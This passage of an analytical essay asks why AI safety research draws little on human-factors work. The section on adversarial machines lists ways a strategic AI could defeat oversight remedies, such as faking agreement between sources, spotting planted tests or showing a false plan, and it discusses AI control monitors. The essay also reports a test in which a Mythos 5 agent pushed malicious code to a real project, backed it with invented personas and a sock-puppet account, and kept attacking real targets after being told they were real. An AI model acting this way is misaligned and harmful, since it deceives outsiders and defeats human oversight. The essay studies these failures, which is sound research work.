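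Andrus and colleagues describe three branches of AI research that deal with people and society. AI safety developed out of concern about extinction, fair machine learning out of concern about inequality, and robotics, which covers robots and vehicles that work among people, out of concern about accidents. They place human factors research, including Bainbridge's work, in the robotics branch. AI safety researchers worked at a more general level and tended to treat robotics as one more area in which to apply formal guarantees. In 2021, researchers in the three branches faced many of the same problems but engaged little with each other.

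In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure one of these gaps. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched safety or ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. Of the collaborations between authors, 83.1 percent were within safety or within ethics.

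The 83.1 percent figure describes only part of the network. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent matched keywords from both lists, and the study classed them as mixed. Safety authors had 73.5 percent of their collaborations within their own group, and ethics authors had 68.2 percent. Combining these percentages gives exactly 83.1 percent when the calculation excludes mixed authors. The remaining authors still collaborate mostly within their own field. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one.

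Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their underlying results count authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 86.4 percent. The result is therefore weak evidence of a divide specific to safety and ethics, because a few prolific people connect most of this network whatever they work on.

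More importantly, the study measures the distance between safety and ethics, and human factors belongs to neither field. None of the twelve conferences specialises in it. Roytburg and Miller counted "human-in-the-loop", "meaningful human control" and "sociotechnical perspective" as ethics keywords, and "scalable oversight" as a safety keyword. A paper on how tired reviewers miss a machine's mistakes could therefore count as either, or not appear at all. Counting how often AI safety papers cite Bainbridge, Hoc or Hollnagel would give more direct evidence than co-authorship does, because people can read a literature without writing with the researchers who produced it.

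### Signs of uptake

Some safety researchers do use this work. Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent, and Google DeepMind treats the design of help for raters as a problem in human-computer interaction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *What Is AI Safety?* that it is increasingly popular to think of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, but they prefer a broader definition that covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI.

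The most explicit proposal is *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), whose 14 authors include established safety researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger. The paper calls for the field to study AI systems as parts of larger sociotechnical systems, in which risks arise from how people and technology interact as well as from the technology. Its keywords include science and technology studies but not human factors.

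A Stanford workshop in November 2023 had a similar emphasis and brought safety researchers together with researchers who study fairness and accountability. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes two projects on whose values should shape a model. Google DeepMind held focus groups with members of marginalised groups in the United States. Anthropic and a partner organisation let about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a model and vote on them. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias. Projects like these give more people a say in how a model should behave, but they don't help the person who has to monitor it.

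Governments and companies have taken some steps too. The blog of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists a call for research on "systemic AI safety", with grants of up to £200,000, and several studies of how AI influences people (AISI, 2026). Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Evaluators inside a company can see deadlines, staffing and what happens to warnings, which they can't see by testing a model from outside. The METR staff may not study these things, though, since METR is best known for measuring what models can do.

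Most of this activity is recent, and only a small part of it draws on research about people at work. "Limited use" therefore seems a fair description, although it is not a measurement.

### A field that began with a machine's goals

One explanation is that AI safety researchers were trying to solve a different problem. In the 1960 essay that also inspired assistance games, Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that this view places the danger in the machine itself and not in how people use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the worry into arguments about superintelligent agents. A researcher who fears that such an agent will pursue the wrong goal has little reason to study the working conditions of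 its overseers, such as the length of their shifts.

The way researchers talk about their field fits this explanation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would agree that AI safety covers any work to prevent harm from AI. But the same researchers often define the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and treat topics such as bias or privacy as marginal.

But the founding problem probably influenced how researchers imagined the overseer more than it kept the overseer out of their work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, included scalable oversight as one of its five problems. In that problem, the human supplies correct judgements, but too few of them. Someone who thinks of oversight this way will look for methods that need fewer judgements, and may not ask why the four-hundredth judgement of the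 day is worse than the fourth.

### Separate forums, funders and deadlines

Institutions may also have kept the fields apart. At the Stanford workshop, Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, described AI safety as an "epistemic culture" with its own terms, source texts and claims to knowledge. Its members maintain it through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. One forum, the AI Alignment Forum, accepts contributions only from people its moderators regard as experts, so it partly takes the place of a journal.

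Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which is based on interviews, reports something similar. Programmes outside universities train many new researchers, and a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, funds much of the work. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups concerned with transformative AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet has no obvious reason to exaggerate the field's insularity.

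Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, once asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. They tended to answer that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Academics who study language have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep reinventing their methods. Researchers who overlook others studying the same models are unlikely to have kept up with experiments on process control from the 1980s, so their limited use of this literature need not reflect hostility to social science.

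However, a close network can also spread ideas quickly. Ahmed noted how fast the forums record what the community knows, and a good summary of automation research could presumably reach most of the field within days. Isolation explains why few people would find this literature on their own, but it explains less well why the idea would fail to catch on once someone had introduced it.

The pace of AI development is a related reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". A researcher who expects human-level AI within two years is unlikely to want to spend one year studying whether developers lose skill. The people Rismani's group interviewed about STPA had the same doubt about slow methods.

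But this hurry limits new studies more than the use of old results. Bainbridge's paper is only seven pages long in the edition that Andrus and colleagues cite. Some experiments on people are also fast enough for the industry, as Anthropic's test of approval fatigue shows. The hurry probably most affects research on questions such as deskilling, which take time to answer.

### Results that do not fit a benchmark

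AI researchers commonly measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run on a new model. Findings about how people and machines work together are harder to use this way. For example, how many errors a radiologist catches depends on the radiologist, the tool, the kind of scan and how many scans are waiting.

Two of the "abstraction traps" that Andrus and colleagues discuss, borrowing from earlier work on fairness, apply here. In the formalism trap, a mathematical definition leaves out important parts of the human setting. In the portability trap, people apply a solution designed for one setting to another where it doesn't work. A score for "quality of oversight" would risk both. It would treat a particular group's performance as a property of the design, and companies with different staff would then rely on the score.

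Engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion may be right but don't tell them what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. De Winter and Dodou said much the same about the language of partnership in human factors.

An organisation can still measure oversight by planting errors and counting how many an overseer misses, but this is slow, and the result becomes outdated when either the model or the staff changes. The hospital in the earlier example needed three months of planted errors to learn about one developer, while a company can run a benchmark on a new model overnight. A safety team with a new model every few weeks understandably prefers tests that need no people.

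### The quarrel with ethics, and a word with two meanings

Safety and ethics researchers also disagree about priorities. Critics on the ethics side argue that work on unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Safety researchers may also know little about the critics' work. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger told an AI safety audience that the ethics community had a lot of relevant expertise, and that almost nobody in the safety community understood it well.

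Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University and a co-organiser of the Stanford workshop, argued that setting a goal such as "safety" takes both deep technical work and an equally solid understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power.

The arguments of the two sides can even have the same mathematical form. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the inventors of the assistance game, showed this at the workshop using a result from his work with Simon Zhuang. Suppose someone cares about several independent things, but a program optimises a measure that includes only some of them. Under fairly mild assumptions, the program will eventually make the person worse off without limit, because it takes resources from whatever the measure omits. For example, a program scored on packs dispensed in the pharmacy would move staff time from checking to fetching until nobody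 checked anything.

Hadfield-Menell then replaced the one person with a group whose members each care about a different thing. The same mathematics now implies that anyone whose concern the designers leave out will end up worse off than before. Participants pointed out that this may not hold if the concerns depend on each other. For example, if wrong doses caused returns that slowed the pharmacy down, the program would have a reason to keep some checks. The Durham colliery produced a similar effect without any AI when it paid cuttermen by the yard.

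The quarrel does not explain well why AI safety researchers have neglected human factors, a field that took no part in it. Researchers who investigate air crashes and reactor accidents want to prevent disasters, as AI safety researchers do. If the quarrel matters, it is probably because people now associate the word "sociotechnical" with one side, as its place on the list of ethics keywords suggests.

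The word "sociotechnical" can also mislead. A safety researcher who looks it up may find the work of Curtis and colleagues or the Stanford workshop, both mainly concerned with values, institutions and power, and could easily conclude that sociotechnical research has nothing to offer on how to design a warning or staff a night shift. The word "alignment" is no clearer. Valenzuela and Harding report that several speakers found no agreed definition, and one proposed a score from 0 to 1 for the alignment of any two things, from large molecules to the biosphere. Still, confusing vocabulary is only part of the explanation, because "automation bias" and "human factors" are unambiguous and easy to search for.

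### Machines that work against their overseer

The explanations so far concern researchers' habits, but the most serious reason concerns the machines. Human factors researchers developed their methods around autopilots, alarms and control systems. These machines could fail, mislead and confuse, but they did not pursue goals against their operators. An autopilot could hold a course well, but it was not more capable than the pilot at the job as a whole. AI safety researchers worry about systems that might differ in both respects, and several of the standard human factors remedies depend on the machine being neither adversarial nor more capable overall than its operator.

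| Remedy | What it takes for granted | What a strategic or more capable AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two sources of information | Errors are accidental | Make both sources agree |
| Plant errors to measure attention | Real errors are about as easy to spot | Choose errors that are harder to spot, or recognise the test |
| Display the machine's plan | The display shows what the machine will do | Show one plan and carry out another |
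| Keep the operator in practice | A skilled person can judge the work and take over | Produce work that no amount of practice enables a person to judge |

The pharmacy's developer shows how much the first of these differences can matter. If the agent's dangerous requests are accidents spread evenly over the day's work, about 30 percent will get through, as with the planted errors. An agent that waited until the second hour of a session, when the developer was less alert, would get 44 percent through. If it also picked requests more subtle than the planted errors, the measured miss rate would no longer be an upper limit on the share that got through.

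Greater AI capability makes human oversight harder even if the AI has no bad intentions. Bainbridge advised keeping operators in practice, which makes sense if a skilled person can do the job. But if an AI designs a drug or computer chip that no human could have designed, even a well-rested, well-trained expert may be unable to tell whether it contains a flaw.

Defenders of the older literature can reasonably answer part of this. Hoc's theory starts from agents whose goals interfere, and the Tavistock researchers studied groups of miners who created work for one another. Managers, like the one at the Durham colliery, have always had to supervise people who know more than they do and have interests of their own. Organisations deal with this by separating duties, rotating staff and hiring outside auditors.

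But these measures also depend on facts about people. An employee who cheats risks their career, and a conspiracy is hard to organise because each person in it might talk. An AI has no career to lose, and thousands of copies of one model may all make the same choice, so a second copy checking the first lacks the independence expected of an auditor.

Safety researchers have started to study such arrangements as AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. For example, AISI has tested monitoring systems against coding agents that attempt sabotage. Unlike most human factors research, this work accounts for an adversary. But the people who review the actions a monitor flags still get tired and distracted, like any other overseers.

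The argument that machines may act strategically is a good reason to adapt the older findings, but not to ignore them. The findings on attention, workload and incentives are about people, so they hold whatever the machine's goals are. The findings on cross-checking a machine need much more caution.

### The test that reached the real world

An incident in July 2026 can be used to compare an explanation based on a model's dispositions with one based on the arrangements around it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks, which the institute ran 122 times with AI agents using seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade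 the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

The report's figures allow a comparison of the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The test's setup explains much of what happened. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity, but nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider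 it quickly enough as models improved.

The models' dispositions explain why one of them caused most of the trouble. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes replays run by AISI, whose researchers edited the model's notes to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the attack rate. When asked separately, the model often agreed that an attack would do harm, but when it went ahead, it tended to reason that the target must be simulated.

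Both sets of numbers have limitations. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 83 percent figure applies to a moment chosen from a run that had already gone wrong, whereas Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its original runs. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, since it also occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed.

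Both explanations remain valid. The attack would probably not have happened with another model under the same arrangements, and it could not have happened if Mythos 5 had lacked access to the open internet. Asking which was the "real" cause repeats the dispute over whether to blame the operator or the company in the Tempe case. It is more useful to ask what changes follow from each explanation.

AISI is changing the arrangements by adding finer controls on internet access, monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. Engineers know how to build these safeguards, but changing a model's disposition is harder. When Anthropic investigated other incidents in which its models had misbehaved during tests, it could not find a single root cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, although such reasoning had become less common across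 its released models over time. Replacing one model is not a lasting solution either, because AISI later found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors.

On the other hand, AISI's new controls protect only AISI's tests. Thousands of companies will later use the same model, with the same dispositions, and many of them will have careless arrangements. Anthropic has publicly addressed both sides. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the company called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October, Anthropic described its models' own behaviour as critical to their safety.

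The experience of the people affected is at least as instructive. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no part in the test, warned the maintainer about the code. The agent argued back. Then, from a second account it had also created, it claimed to have reviewed the code and supported it. Demir did not know that the same AI was behind both accounts, and he began to doubt his judgement, which was correct.

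Hutchins's cockpit has no close parallel to this, because two dials that share an error don't present themselves as independent sources. Demir settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment, where the agent's arguments did not affect the result, and also used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate the code. Like the pharmacy technicians, Demir did a check that nobody had assigned. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

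### If the technical problem were solved

Some AI safety researchers argue that their field would need an understanding of social conditions even if it achieved its technical goals. An AI that does whatever its user intends will help a user who intends to build a dangerous AI. Tools that reveal how a model works help developers correct it, but also help them improve it faster. On this view, whether any technical advance makes people safer depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

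Others in the field reply that this proves less than it seems to. If the main danger is that nobody can get a powerful AI to do what they intend, a method for making it obey is valuable on average, even though some people will misuse it. This is a fair defence of technical work, but the method's average value depends on who is likely to have the AI and what pressures they face, so a researcher who relies on this defence is already making assumptions about society.

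Krueger's talk adds that a company has no reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger calls this stretch the "ditch of danger". The company then has a strong incentive to release the system, because it collects all the profit but bears only part of the risk. Partial progress on alignment could therefore increase the danger for a time. Uber's software was in a similar position in 2018, when it drove well enough for managers to remove the second person from the car but couldn't predict where Elaine Herzberg was going.

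Human oversight is slow, which makes the incentive worse. Krueger points out that colleagues may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI that acted on its own results would need only a fraction of a second. A company that keeps people in the loop may lose to one that doesn't. Human factors researchers can estimate how many agents one person can supervise properly, but a company won't hire enough supervisors because of that estimate if its competitors manage with fewer.
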